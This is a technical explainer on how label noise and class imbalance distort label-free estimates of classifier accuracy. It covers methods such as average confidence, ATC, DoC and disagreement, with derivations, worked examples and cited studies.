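# How label noise and class imbalance affect label-free estimates of model accuracy

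## What label-free accuracy estimators are and which labels they still use

A label-free accuracy estimator predicts how often a classifier is right on new, unlabelled data. It uses the classifier's outputs and usually some labelled data of the kind the classifier was trained on. Other names for the task include automatic model evaluation and unsupervised accuracy estimation.

Skin-lesion diagnosis is a typical case. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of lesions into seven classes, using one public collection, HAM10000, for all training and validation. They then ran the network on seven collections from other institutions. A clinic that adopts such a network has plenty of photographs but no expert diagnoses to check it against, and must still estimate how accurate it is on the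 clinic's own patients. The accuracy measured on the original collection is a poor estimate. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) ran twelve image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, on other picture sets with the same kinds of object. Accuracy differed from the ImageNet figure by 23 percentage points on average.

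The source data are the labelled data used to train the classifier and fit the estimator, and the source validation set is the part kept out of training. The target data are the new, unlabelled data. Researchers who test an estimator usually have labels for the target data, but they use these scoring labels only to check the estimate.

Label noise and class imbalance are common in practice, and both distort the estimates. Label noise means that some source labels are wrong. Class imbalance means that some classes are much rarer than others, often in different proportions at the new site than at the old one. Where either problem affects an estimate depends on what the estimator computes and which labels it still needs.

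How the target differs from the source also matters. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of label to input stays the same. For example, the new clinic sees more large, dark lesions, but a lesion of a given appearance is as likely to be a melanoma as before. In symbols, $p_t(y|x)=p_s(y|x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label, and $s$ and $t$ stand for source and target. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The clinic might receive more melanomas, for example, but they look like those in the source. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines this formally as $p_t(y)\neq p_s(y)$ with $p_t(x|y)=p_s(x|y)$. A real change of site can mix the two shifts or fit neither definition.

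### How the estimators work

The confidence $c(x)$ is the largest class probability that the classifier outputs for an example $x$. Let $A_S$ be the accuracy on the source validation set, $C_S$ and $C_T$ the average confidence on the source and target data, and $\hat A_T$ the estimate of target accuracy.

The simplest estimator is average confidence. With $m$ target examples,

$$\hat A_T = C_T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(x_i).$$

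If the confidences average 0.85, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate is exact for a calibrated classifier, meaning one that is right on 70% of the examples with confidence 0.7, on 90% of those with confidence 0.9, and so on. But the classifier has to be calibrated on the target, and modern neural networks are often overconfident even on data like their training data. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. The temperature is chosen on the source validation set. In the version that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues describe, it is chosen to make average confidence equal to validation accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, found that scaling cut the estimator's average error on natural variants of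 ImageNet from 18.13 to 6.02 points. Unlike raw average confidence, the scaled version still needs source labels after the classifier is trained.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). This method finds the confidence threshold $t$ for which the share of source validation examples above $t$ equals the source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above $t$.

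$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[c(x_j)>t]=A_S, \qquad \hat A_T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1[c(x_i)>t]$$

Here $n$ is the size of the validation set, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 validation examples. The threshold is then a value with 900 validation confidences above it and 100 below, say 0.62. If 780 of 1,000 target examples have a confidence above 0.62, the estimate is 78%.

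The method depends on fitting the threshold to source accuracy. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng had tried fixed thresholds on a digit classifier whose true accuracy on the USPS set of handwritten digits was 64.08%. A threshold of 0.7 gave an estimate of 43.60%, and one of 0.9 gave 32.94%.

In practice, one tries every score in the validation set as the threshold and keeps the one with the smallest mismatch. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, by Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, describes this procedure and shows that only the order of the scores matters. With two classes, maximum confidence, negative entropy (another measure of how peaked the output is) and most other common scores put the examples in the same order and so give the same ATC estimate, but with three or more classes the estimates can differ.

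An ATC threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Some wrong answers lie above it and some right answers below, and on the source validation set the two counts are equal by construction. On the target nothing forces them to be equal. It follows from the formula that

$$\hat A_T - A_T = (\text{share wrong and above } t) - (\text{share right and below } t),$$

so the estimate is correct only if the balance survives the move.

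Difference of confidences (DoC), from Guillory and colleagues, starts from source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\hat A_T = A_S-(C_S-C_T).$$

With a source accuracy of 90%, a source confidence of 95% and a target confidence of 85%, the estimate is 80%, where average confidence alone would give 85%. The estimate's error is $(C_T-A_T)-(C_S-A_S)$, so DoC is still accurate for an overconfident classifier as long as the overconfidence is equally large on source and target. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) prints the formula in the same form. The version in the paper by Garg and colleagues, written for error instead of accuracy, has its sign reversed, so that estimated error falls when confidence falls.

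A different idea uses two classifiers. One trains the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds, giving $h$ and $h'$, and takes the share of target examples on which they disagree as the error:

$$\hat A_T = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\neq h'(x_i)].$$

Two networks can make the same mistake, so their disagreement rate need not match their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the two rates are equal on average if the whole ensemble of possible training runs is calibrated on the data in question. For two classes, take all examples for which a share $q$ of the runs outputs class 0. Two runs drawn at random disagree on such an example with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that a share $q$ of these examples truly belongs to class 0. A random run is wrong on those with probability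 $1-q$ and on the rest with probability $q$, so its error rate across these examples is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. At $q=0.8$ both are 32%.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Jiang and colleagues' networks with different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of test examples and erred on 33.7%. The method's weakness, as they concede, is that checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data.

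The last approach with a formula of its own is score plus regression. It replaces a theory of confidence with a fitted line, and Deng and Zheng set the pattern. They took a labelled set of photographs from the source, cut out the objects, pasted them onto random backgrounds and applied changes such as rotation or altered brightness. Repeating this gave 1,600 altered copies, all with known labels because the objects had not changed. For each copy they measured the classifier's true accuracy and computed a score $s$, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the network's internal features on the copy and on the training data. Then they fitted

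$$\hat A = w_1 s + w_0$$

on 1,000 of the copies. For a target set, one computes its score and reads the accuracy off the line. Any other number computable without target labels can take the place of the Fréchet distance. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, describe the general recipe as regression on pairs of a shift descriptor and a true accuracy, and point out that the fit belongs to one classifier: a new network needs a new line.

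A regression line fitted on artificial changes can fail on real ones. When Guillory and colleagues fitted on artificial corruptions and tested on natural image sets, average confidence had a mean error of 9.2 points, and every regression on a feature distance did worse. A regression on the difference of confidences (DoC) reduced the error to 5.0 points. Garg and colleagues tested the same regression on animal photographs, with subgroups in the target that were absent from the source. Fitting the line reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC, which uses no regression, had an error of 10.22 points.

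Another family of estimators uses how evenly predictions are spread across the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls this dispersity and counts the nuclear norm and confidence optimal transport (COT) among the scores that combine it with confidence.

### Which labels remain, and where noise and imbalance enter

"Label-free" means only that an estimator uses no labels from the target data. The table lists what each estimator takes from source labels, apart from those used to train the classifier, and what must be true of the target's classes for its estimate to be right. The entries follow from the estimators' formulas.

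| Estimator | Source labels it uses | What must hold for the target's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, raw | None | Confidence matches accuracy at the target's class frequencies |
| Average confidence, temperature-scaled | Validation labels, in some versions only through source accuracy | The temperature that suits the source's class frequencies also suits the target's |
| ATC | Source accuracy | Wrong answers above the threshold still balance right answers below it |
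| DoC | Source accuracy | Overconfidence is equally large at both sets of class frequencies |
| Disagreement | None | The ensemble of training runs is calibrated at the target's class frequencies |
| Score plus regression | Labelled altered copies of source data | A line fitted at the copies' class frequencies also fits the target |
| Spread of predictions: nuclear norm | None for the score; labelled sets to convert it into an accuracy | Classes are about equally common |
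| Spread of predictions: COT | Source class frequencies | Class frequencies are those of the source |

Label noise can affect the estimate in any row whose middle column is not "None". For ATC and DoC, it enters only through a single number, $A_S$. If wrong labels distort $A_S$, they distort both estimates, because temperature scaling, DoC and ATC all take validation accuracy as the value to match, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues observe. In score plus regression, every altered copy inherits its labels from the same set, so one wrong label recurs in all the copies that contain the example, and making more copies does not average it out.

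The estimators in the two rows marked "None" also depend on labels, because the classifier is trained on source labels that may be wrong. The disagreement estimator requires training it twice.

Class imbalance can affect every method in the table, because each condition in the right-hand column can fail when class proportions change. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) warn in *ALSA* that average confidence and ATC can both mislead when classes that were scarce in training are common in the target.

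### Why no estimator works for every kind of shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, neither a better formula nor more unlabelled target data can remove these conditions. Suppose we know the joint distribution of source inputs and labels, and the distribution of target inputs, exactly. We can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if this knowledge also determines $p_t(y|x)$, the way target labels depend on target inputs.

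The proof for two classes constructs a classifier from two labelling rules, P and Q, that both fit everything known. On each input where P and Q differ, the classifier outputs the label that is less probable under P than under Q, so it makes more errors if P is true than if Q is true. Because the available data are the same in both cases, any estimator must get at least one of the two error rates wrong.

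In an invented example, the source data cover 1,000 patients, half of them sick. A dark patch appears on the scans of 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and the classifier outputs "sick" whenever there is a patch. It classifies 450 sick and 350 healthy patients correctly, so its source accuracy is 80%. None of the scans at a new hospital are labelled, and 42% of them show a patch, compared with 60% at the source.

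Suppose the change is a label shift. Sick patients still show a patch 90% of the time and healthy patients 30% of the time, so the share of sick patients $\pi$ must satisfy $0.9\pi+0.3(1-\pi)=0.42$, which gives $\pi=0.2$. Accuracy is then $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.7$, or 74%.

Suppose instead that it is a covariate shift. The rates from the source then still apply, so 75% of the patients with a patch are sick and 87.5% of those without one are healthy. Accuracy is $0.42\times0.75+0.58\times0.875$, or 82.25%.

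The same source data and the same scans are therefore consistent with accuracy falling by six points or rising by more than two. Average confidence and DoC both predict the rise, without any warning that accuracy may have fallen. If the classifier's confidences are perfectly calibrated on the source, at 0.75 for scans with a patch and 0.875 for scans without, their target average is 82.25%, and DoC gives the same number, $80-(80-82.25)$. Both estimates are exact under covariate shift and more than eight points too high under label shift. This result comes from the formulas rather than an experiment, but it shows that good calibration on the source does not protect against a change in class frequencies.

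Garg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two overlapping bell curves, one per class, mixed in different proportions in the source and target. The covariate-shift and label-shift errors coincide when the source is balanced and the cut-off is midway between the curves, so their claim that the two errors differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. The claim comes from a sign mistake, but the theorem still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

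More unlabelled target data do not help, because they describe the target inputs more precisely but cannot show which of the compatible labelling mechanisms applies. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a parallel conclusion for a related problem, constructing sets of plausible labels with a guaranteed hit rate for each class. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes identifying the type of shift from unlabelled data as generally difficult or impossible, so one usually cannot use those data to choose the matching estimator.

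An added assumption about how the source and target data differ does help. Someone who knows that only the class frequencies have changed can weight each source example by $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ and recompute the accuracy. In the example, sick patients get the weight $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and healthy ones $0.8/0.5=1.6$. The 50 errors on the sick and 150 on the healthy then count as 20 and 240, for an error rate of 26% and an accuracy of 74%, as before. Under covariate shift, the weight is $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. Both calculations use the label of each source example, so label noise can affect both.

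### Absolute error and correlation

To test an estimator, researchers apply it to many target sets and compare the estimates with the accuracies that the scoring labels give. They do this in two ways. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Over $K$ target sets,

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\hat A_k-A_k|.$$

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap between estimated and true accuracy in 18 dataset settings. The average gap was 8.45 points for ATC, 12.30 for average confidence, 12.70 for DoC and 14.87 for disagreement. The paper's own method, which uses a large outside model as well as the classifier, had an average gap of 6.53 points. The ranking differs in some settings. For a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the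 gap was less than two points for average confidence and DoC but more than ten for ATC. Such differences would be expected if each estimator relies on an assumption that suits only some shifts.

Correlation is a less demanding test of a score. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in true accuracy a linear function of the score explains, with a maximum of 1. Deng and colleagues use it to compare twelve scores. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$, measure only whether the score puts the target sets in the right order. Correlation measures suit scores that are not on an accuracy scale, such as the Fréchet distance. They are also useful to a hospital group that wants to know which of its sites to inspect first.

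An estimator can have a high $R^2$ and rank correlation with true accuracy and still give inaccurate estimates. If the true accuracies at three sites are 60%, 70% and 80% and an estimator returns 80%, 90% and 100%, both correlations are perfect but the MAE is 20 points. Jiang and colleagues' tests of the disagreement estimator show a milder version of this problem. $R^2$ and Kendall's $\tau$ were generally above 0.85, but when the two networks were trained on the same data, the true error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so a disagreement of 30% could accompany an error of 39%.

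Deng and Zheng ran into a second difficulty, which is that the correlation can be measured on one set of data and the estimate made on another. On their altered copies, Fréchet distance and accuracy had a very strong rank correlation of about −0.91 (negative because accuracy falls as distance grows). The line fitted to those copies gave estimates about 14 points too low on two other datasets: 50.14% for the USPS digits, where the true accuracy was 64.08%, and 79.77% for the Caltech photographs, where it was 93.40%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the same method's estimate was within a point of the true accuracy.

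A low MAE can also make an estimator look better than it is. If every target set in a test has an accuracy between 88% and 92%, a rule that always predicts 90% is never off by more than two points, even though it uses no information about the target. A reported MAE is more informative when compared with the MAE of using the source accuracy as the estimate. In the ImageNet tests by Guillory and colleagues, that baseline had an MAE of 23 points.

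Whether a test detects damage from label noise can depend on the measure it uses. DoC adds the measured source accuracy $A_S$ into its estimate, so if wrong validation labels lower $A_S$ by five points, every estimate for that classifier also drops by five points. Because the shift is uniform, the classifier's $R^2$ and rank correlation across target sets do not change.

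## How wrong labels in the source validation set change each estimate

Suppose a hospital has a trained classifier that it will not retrain, and some labels in the source validation set are wrong. These errors change the measured source accuracy $A_S$ and everything the hospital fits to it, but they do not change the classifier's answers or confidences. Wrong training labels are a separate problem because they change the classifier itself.

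No published study appears to directly compare the estimators under this kind of noise. Garg and colleagues used the source labels as supplied in their main comparison, which covered 20 combinations of data and shift. The effects on DoC, ATC and regression must therefore be derived from the formulas. For temperature scaling, Penso (2025) reports measurements in a doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*.

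### Measured accuracy under symmetric noise

Let $a$ be the classifier's true accuracy on the source validation set, $\tilde a$ the accuracy measured against the noisy labels, $K$ the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ the label noise rate. An answer counts as correct in two cases. Either the classifier and the label are both right, which has probability $a(1-\varepsilon)$, or both are wrong and happen to agree. The classifier errs with probability $1-a$, and the label then falls on the same wrong class with probability $\varepsilon/(K-1)$, because symmetric noise spreads wrong labels evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. So

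$$\tilde a = a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}.$$

Penso derives the same equation for groups of examples with similar confidence and notes that the noise changes each group's accuracy but not its average confidence.

With ten classes, a true accuracy of 90% and a noise rate of 10%, the formula gives a measured accuracy of $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1/9=0.811$, which is 8.9 points too low. Out of 1,000 validation examples, the classifier is right on 900, but 90 of those have a wrong label, so only 810 are counted as correct. Of its 100 errors, ten also have a wrong label, and about one of those labels matches the classifier's answer, so about one error is counted as correct too.

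Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

$$a-\tilde a=\frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\left(a-\frac1K\right).$$

The error is proportional to how far the classifier's true accuracy is above chance. In the ten-class example, it is 8.9 points at a true accuracy of 90%, 4.4 at 50%, 2.2 at 30% and zero at 10%, which is chance level. The number of classes has much less effect. At 90% true accuracy and 10% noise, measured accuracy is 82.0% with two classes and 81.0% with a thousand.

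Adding validation data does not remove the bias caused by wrong labels. The standard error of the measured accuracy falls from about 1.2 points with 1,000 examples to about 0.1 with 100,000, but the measurement still centres on 81.1%.

Published noise rates follow two conventions. A "10%" rate can mean that 10% of labels are changed to a different class, or that 10% are redrawn at random from all the classes, including the right one. Penso uses both. The second convention makes only 9% of the labels wrong with ten classes, and only 5% with two.

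### Difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence

DoC passes the 8.9-point error on unchanged, whatever the target. An estimate of 80% becomes 71.1%.

With ATC, the error moves the threshold. Only 81.1% of validation confidences must now lie above it instead of 90%, so the threshold rises from $t$ to some higher value $t'$. The estimate loses every target example whose confidence lies between the two:

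$$\hat A_T^{\text{noisy}}-\hat A_T^{\text{clean}}=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb 1[t<c(x_i)\le t'].$$

This band holds 8.9% of the source validation examples by construction, but it can hold any share of the target examples. The counts below are invented, with 1,000 examples in each set.

| Confidence (invented data) | Source validation | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.62 | 100 | 220 | 300 |
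| 0.62 to 0.80 | 89 | 190 | 50 |
| Above 0.80 | 811 | 590 | 650 |
| Estimate with correct labels (threshold 0.62) | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| Estimate with noisy labels (threshold 0.80) | 81.1% | 59% | 65% |

The same wrong labels lower the estimate by 19 points for target A and 5 points for target B. They also reverse the ranking of the two targets, which cannot happen with DoC.

Losses above 8.9 points are probably more common than smaller ones. Neural networks tend to give most source examples a confidence close to 1, so the threshold may have to rise a long way to exclude another 8.9% of them. If a shift makes the network less confident on target examples, many of them will fall between the old and new thresholds.

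Wrong labels can also affect ATC through temperature scaling, which Garg and colleagues apply before they fit the threshold. On natural variants of ImageNet, this scaling cut the error of ATC with maximum confidence from 3.88 to 2.17 points. Fitting the temperature to wrong labels may reduce that gain. With two classes, the temperature does not affect ATC's estimate, because changing it leaves the examples in the same order of confidence.

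### Average confidence

Raw average confidence uses no validation labels, so errors in them don't affect it unless temperature scaling is applied. If the errors make the classifier look less accurate than it is, they also make it look more overconfident, so the fitted temperature is higher and every confidence is lower. When Penso raised the noise rate in the validation labels from 0 to 40%, the fitted temperature rose roughly linearly.

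Penso also measured the effect of scaling with noisy labels on networks trained with correct labels. Calibration error was the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 equal groups of test images with similar confidence. At a noise rate of 20%, a ResNet-50 network for the skin lesions of HAM10000 had a calibration error of 3.51 points without scaling, 1.98 with a temperature fitted to correct labels and 18.75 with one fitted to noisy labels. For a smaller network on chest X-rays, the three figures were 1.92, 1.52 and 11.90. In both cases, scaling with noisy labels gave a larger error than not scaling. On a third collection, of colon tissue, the same small network had a high error of 13.14 points without scaling, and scaling with noisy labels reduced it slightly to 11.94.

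These figures can be compared with the formula. If the fitted temperature brings average confidence down to the measured accuracy, the shortfall should equal $a-\tilde a$. The skin-lesion network had seven classes and a true accuracy of 91.06%, so the predicted shortfall is 17.9 points, close to the 18.75 that Penso measured. For the X-rays, with 15 classes and an accuracy of 65.80%, the predicted shortfall is 12.7 points and the measured one is 11.90. The prediction is less accurate for the colon network, at 16.6 points compared with 11.94 measured. All the test images came from the same source as the validation set, so these results don't show how large the error would be on a shifted target.

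The drop in average confidence could well be larger on such a target than on the source, because a higher temperature does not lower all confidences equally. Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier spreads the remaining probability evenly over the nine it does not predict. If noise makes the temperature 1.5 times too high, a confidence of 0.99 falls by 8 points to 0.91, while one of 0.60 falls by 21 points to 0.39. A confidence of 0.20 falls by only 4 points because it is already near the minimum of 0.10. A target with many mid-range confidences will therefore lose more than the source did.

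The same effect occurs in DoC if the hospital computes its confidences after scaling. When the temperature makes $C_S$ equal to the measured accuracy, $A_S$ and $C_S$ cancel in the DoC formula and only $C_T$ remains. DoC then gives the same estimate as scaled average confidence, with the same error.

Symmetric noise lowers the DoC, ATC and scaled average confidence estimates. Covariate shift often raises them because the classifier remains overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so the two errors can offset each other. If DoC overestimates accuracy at a site by 12 points, the noise in the ten-class example reduces the error to about 3 points. When adding wrong labels lowers the MAE, this offset may be the reason, so the drop alone doesn't show that the estimator is robust.

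### Score plus regression

Because all the altered copies inherit the same wrong labels, every training accuracy passes through the same straight-line map. With ten classes and 10% noise the map is

$$\tilde a = 0.011+0.889\,a.$$

Fitting a least-squares line to the mapped accuracies gives the original line with the same map applied, so the new estimate is $0.011+0.889\,\hat A$, where $\hat A$ is the estimate that correct labels would have given. If $\hat A$ is exactly right, the noisy estimate is 8.9 points low when the target's true accuracy is 90%, 4.4 points low at 50% and 2.2 points low at 30%. DoC would be 8.9 points low at all three. The regression's error is therefore largest on the targets where the classifier is most accurate, and close to zero where the classifier almost completely fails.

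Fitting methods that resist outliers do not help, because wrong labels move all the points together and create no outliers. The fitted line still runs through the middle of the points.

### Why R² and rank correlation barely register the damage

Like the uniform drop in DoC's estimates, the straight-line map leaves both $R^2$ and rank correlation unchanged, as long as it slopes upwards. With symmetric noise, it slopes upwards whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% with ten classes. A researcher will therefore find that the line fits the altered copies about as well as before, and that the estimates correlate about as well with true accuracies on new targets, but can detect the problem by measuring MAE.

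The invariance is exact only on average, because the number of wrong labels that fall on correctly classified examples varies from copy to copy. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them mislabelled, this variation scatters the measured accuracies around the straight line by roughly half a point. That is very little when the copies' accuracies range over tens of points, but it would matter if they all lay within two or three points of one another.

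A nonlinear scale also breaks the invariance. Some researchers convert accuracies to log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, before fitting a line. On that scale, the noise in the ten-class example lowers an accuracy of 90% by 0.74, one of 50% by 0.18 and one of 30% by 0.11. The noisy values are no longer a linear function of the clean ones, so $R^2$ changes somewhat, but the order of the points stays the same. ATC and temperature-scaled average confidence also change nonlinearly, but less regularly, because the drop in each estimate depends on the target's distribution of confidences. For ATC, even the ranking can change, as targets A and B show.

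### When the noise is not symmetric

Real mislabelling is seldom symmetric. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, distinguish three types of label noise. Noise is "completely at random" if every example is equally likely to be mislabelled, as with slips of the hand. It is "at random" if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and "not at random" if it also depends on the example itself, as when a blurred photograph misleads the annotator. They see this last type in data labelled by simple rules, such as one that marks any film review containing "pleasant" as positive. In their 19 rule-labelled datasets, between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong.

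One identity covers all three types. Let $r$ be the share of examples on which the classifier is right and the label wrong, and $g$ the share on which the classifier is wrong and the label repeats its mistake. Then

$$\tilde a=a-r+g.$$

In the ten-class example, $r$ is 9 points and $g$ is only 0.1, so nearly all the error in measured accuracy comes from correct answers marked wrong. Other patterns of noise with the same rate can give very different results, and can even make measured accuracy too high instead of too low. With a true accuracy of 90% and a noise rate of 10%, measured accuracy can be anything from 80%, if every wrong label falls on a correct answer, to 100%, if every wrong label matches one of the classifier's errors.

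**Class-dependent noise.** Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general formula for noise that depends only on the true class:

$$\tilde a=\sum_i p_i\sum_j T_{ij}C_{ij}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of examples in class $i$, $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ has the label $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the classifier predicts $j$ for such an example. Measured accuracy now depends on which mistakes the classifier makes as well as how many.

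For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues imitate plausible confusions by relabelling some trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and by swapping some cats and dogs. If a fifth of the labels in those five classes change, the overall noise rate is 10%, because the ten classes are equally common. A classifier that is right on 90% of every class then has a measured accuracy between 81% and 82%, depending on how many of its errors match the wrong labels. Symmetric noise at the same rate would give about the same measured accuracy.

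More likely, though, the classifier is also less accurate on the classes that people confuse. If it is right on 82% of examples in the five affected classes and 98% in the others, its overall accuracy is still 90%. If all its errors in the affected classes follow the same pattern as the relabelling, measured accuracy is 83.6%, which understates true accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 8.9.

Class-dependent noise can also give two altered copies with the same true accuracy different measured accuracies, because the classifier fails on different classes in each. The regression estimator's straight-line map then no longer holds, and $R^2$ may fall noticeably.

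**Noise on hard examples.** If annotators and the classifier tend to get the same images wrong, $r$ is smaller and $g$ larger than under symmetric noise. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 90% and 10% of the labels are wrong. If half of the wrong labels fall on the classifier's errors, and three in five of those match its prediction, measured accuracy is $90-5+3=88\%$. Correcting this figure as if the noise were symmetric would give an estimated true accuracy of nearly 98%, instead of 90%.

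There is good evidence that human errors cluster in this way. *CAVA* (2026), which describes a method for finding bad training labels, uses a uniform noise model to estimate how many of the flagged labels are wrong. On benchmarks labelled by people, the estimate was 15 to 57 points too low, partly because the errors were concentrated on ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) checked how much human annotators had disagreed about CIFAR-10 images whose labels an algorithm had flagged as likely errors. Annotators disagreed more about these images than about others, but they agreed unanimously on over 30% of the flagged images. Some of those may be false alarms. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used the same kind of algorithm to flag 275 CIFAR-10 test images, and human reviewers confirmed only 54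 as errors.

In the same study, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in the ImageNet validation set. When experts also reviewed a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged, the ImageNet estimate rose to around 20%. Published ImageNet results for accuracy estimators therefore use source accuracies that are already affected by some of these errors.

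Northcutt and colleagues also found that $g$ depends on the network. They ranked 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small one, went from last to first. The large networks had learned the annotators' systematic errors, so the wrong labels raise their measured accuracy. If a hospital uses DoC or ATC to compare a large network with a small one, wrong labels in the source validation set may bias the comparison toward the large one.

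For text, label errors seem, on balance, to make models look worse than they are. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that 6% to 21% of labels in existing datasets were wrong and concluded that language models may perform up to 15% better than their published scores.

**Labels that a model filled in first.** To save time, annotators often review a model's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch. If the suggestions come from the classifier under evaluation, reviewers will let some of its mistakes through, and each of these adds to $g$. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of the validation set, and reviewers accept 60% of its errors but never change a correct label. The noise rate is only 6%, but measured accuracy is 96%, which raises the DoC estimate by six points on every target. The ATC threshold falls, which raises the ATC estimate too.

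Experiments have found inflation of about this size and more. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues asked trained students to label the grammar of 360 sentences, either from scratch or by correcting the output of a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence depend on one another. Another student then reviewed the labels made from scratch. The Turbo parser got 82.29% of words right when scored on the reviewed labels and 89.16% when scored on corrections of its own output. A second parser's score also rose, from 82.05% to 84.86%, when it was scored on the corrections of Turbo's output, so labels based on one model's output can inflate another model's score.

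Berzak and colleagues tested whether the parser's suggestions had simply helped the students make fewer mistakes. They asked judges to compare the labels without knowing where they came from. Where the two sets differed on which word another word depends on, the judges preferred the human labels 64% of the time. Some of the parser's apparent gain therefore came from parser errors that the reviewers had missed.

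The effect was larger on a more subjective task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag 200 quotations about vaccination with up to 20 themes. They scored GPT-4 by F1, which combines the share of its tags that were right with the share of the right tags it found, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against tags from unaided annotators and 0.79 against tags from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Each reference tag needed votes from three of five annotators, so majority voting did not remove the bias. But the unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, so the lower score is not a reliable measure of GPT-4's true performance either.

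### Choosing a model and stating its accuracy

Chen and colleagues argue that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models, which is a different use from estimating accuracy. They assume that a perfect classifier exists and that the noise is class-dependent, with each class getting its correct label more often than any particular wrong one. Under these assumptions, they prove that the perfect classifier also has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels, and that a classifier approaches perfection as its noisy accuracy approaches this maximum.

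By the same theorem, that maximum is $1-\varepsilon$. With 10% noise, a perfect classifier has a measured accuracy of 90%, and DoC would include this ten-point error in its estimate for every target. The paper also shows that, with 1,000 validation examples, measured accuracy has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its expected value by more than 4.8 points. But that expected value is accuracy on noisy labels, so the guarantee does not bound the gap between measured and true accuracy.

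Chen and colleagues found that noisy validation labels worked about as well as clean ones for choosing models. They trained networks on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real label errors, and selected the best version of each network using either 14,000 clean validation labels or 14,000 noisy ones. With standard training, the network selected with clean labels had a test accuracy of 68.99%, and the one selected with noisy labels had 69.12%. With a stronger training method that averages two networks, the figures were 74.65% and 74.18%.

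Measured accuracy rises with true accuracy under symmetric noise, so any two models keep their order apart from sampling error. Under class-dependent noise, the theorem's guarantee covers only the perfect classifier and those close to it. In an example with two equally common classes, the labels are always right for the first class and wrong 40% of the time for the second. One model is right on 80% of the first class and all of the second, for a true accuracy of 90%. Another is right on all of the first and 78% of the second, for 89%. The formula gives measured accuracies of 70% and 77.8%, so the worse model scores higher on the noisy validation set.

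Real label errors also depend on the image, and they can mislead in the same way once they are common enough. In the ImageNet tests by Northcutt and colleagues, removing the label errors left the ranking of the 34 networks largely unchanged. They then randomly discarded correctly labelled images to raise the share of originally mislabelled ones in the test set. Once that share had risen from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, although the larger networks still scored higher on the original labels.

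## How noisy training labels change the classifier being judged

Suppose the hospital has experts correct every label in its source validation set but keeps a classifier it trained on uncorrected labels. The measured source accuracy $A_S$ is now correct. But the classifier makes different mistakes and outputs different confidences than one trained on correct labels would, and every estimator uses the classifier's predictions or confidences. How this affects each estimate depends largely on whether the network memorises the wrong labels.

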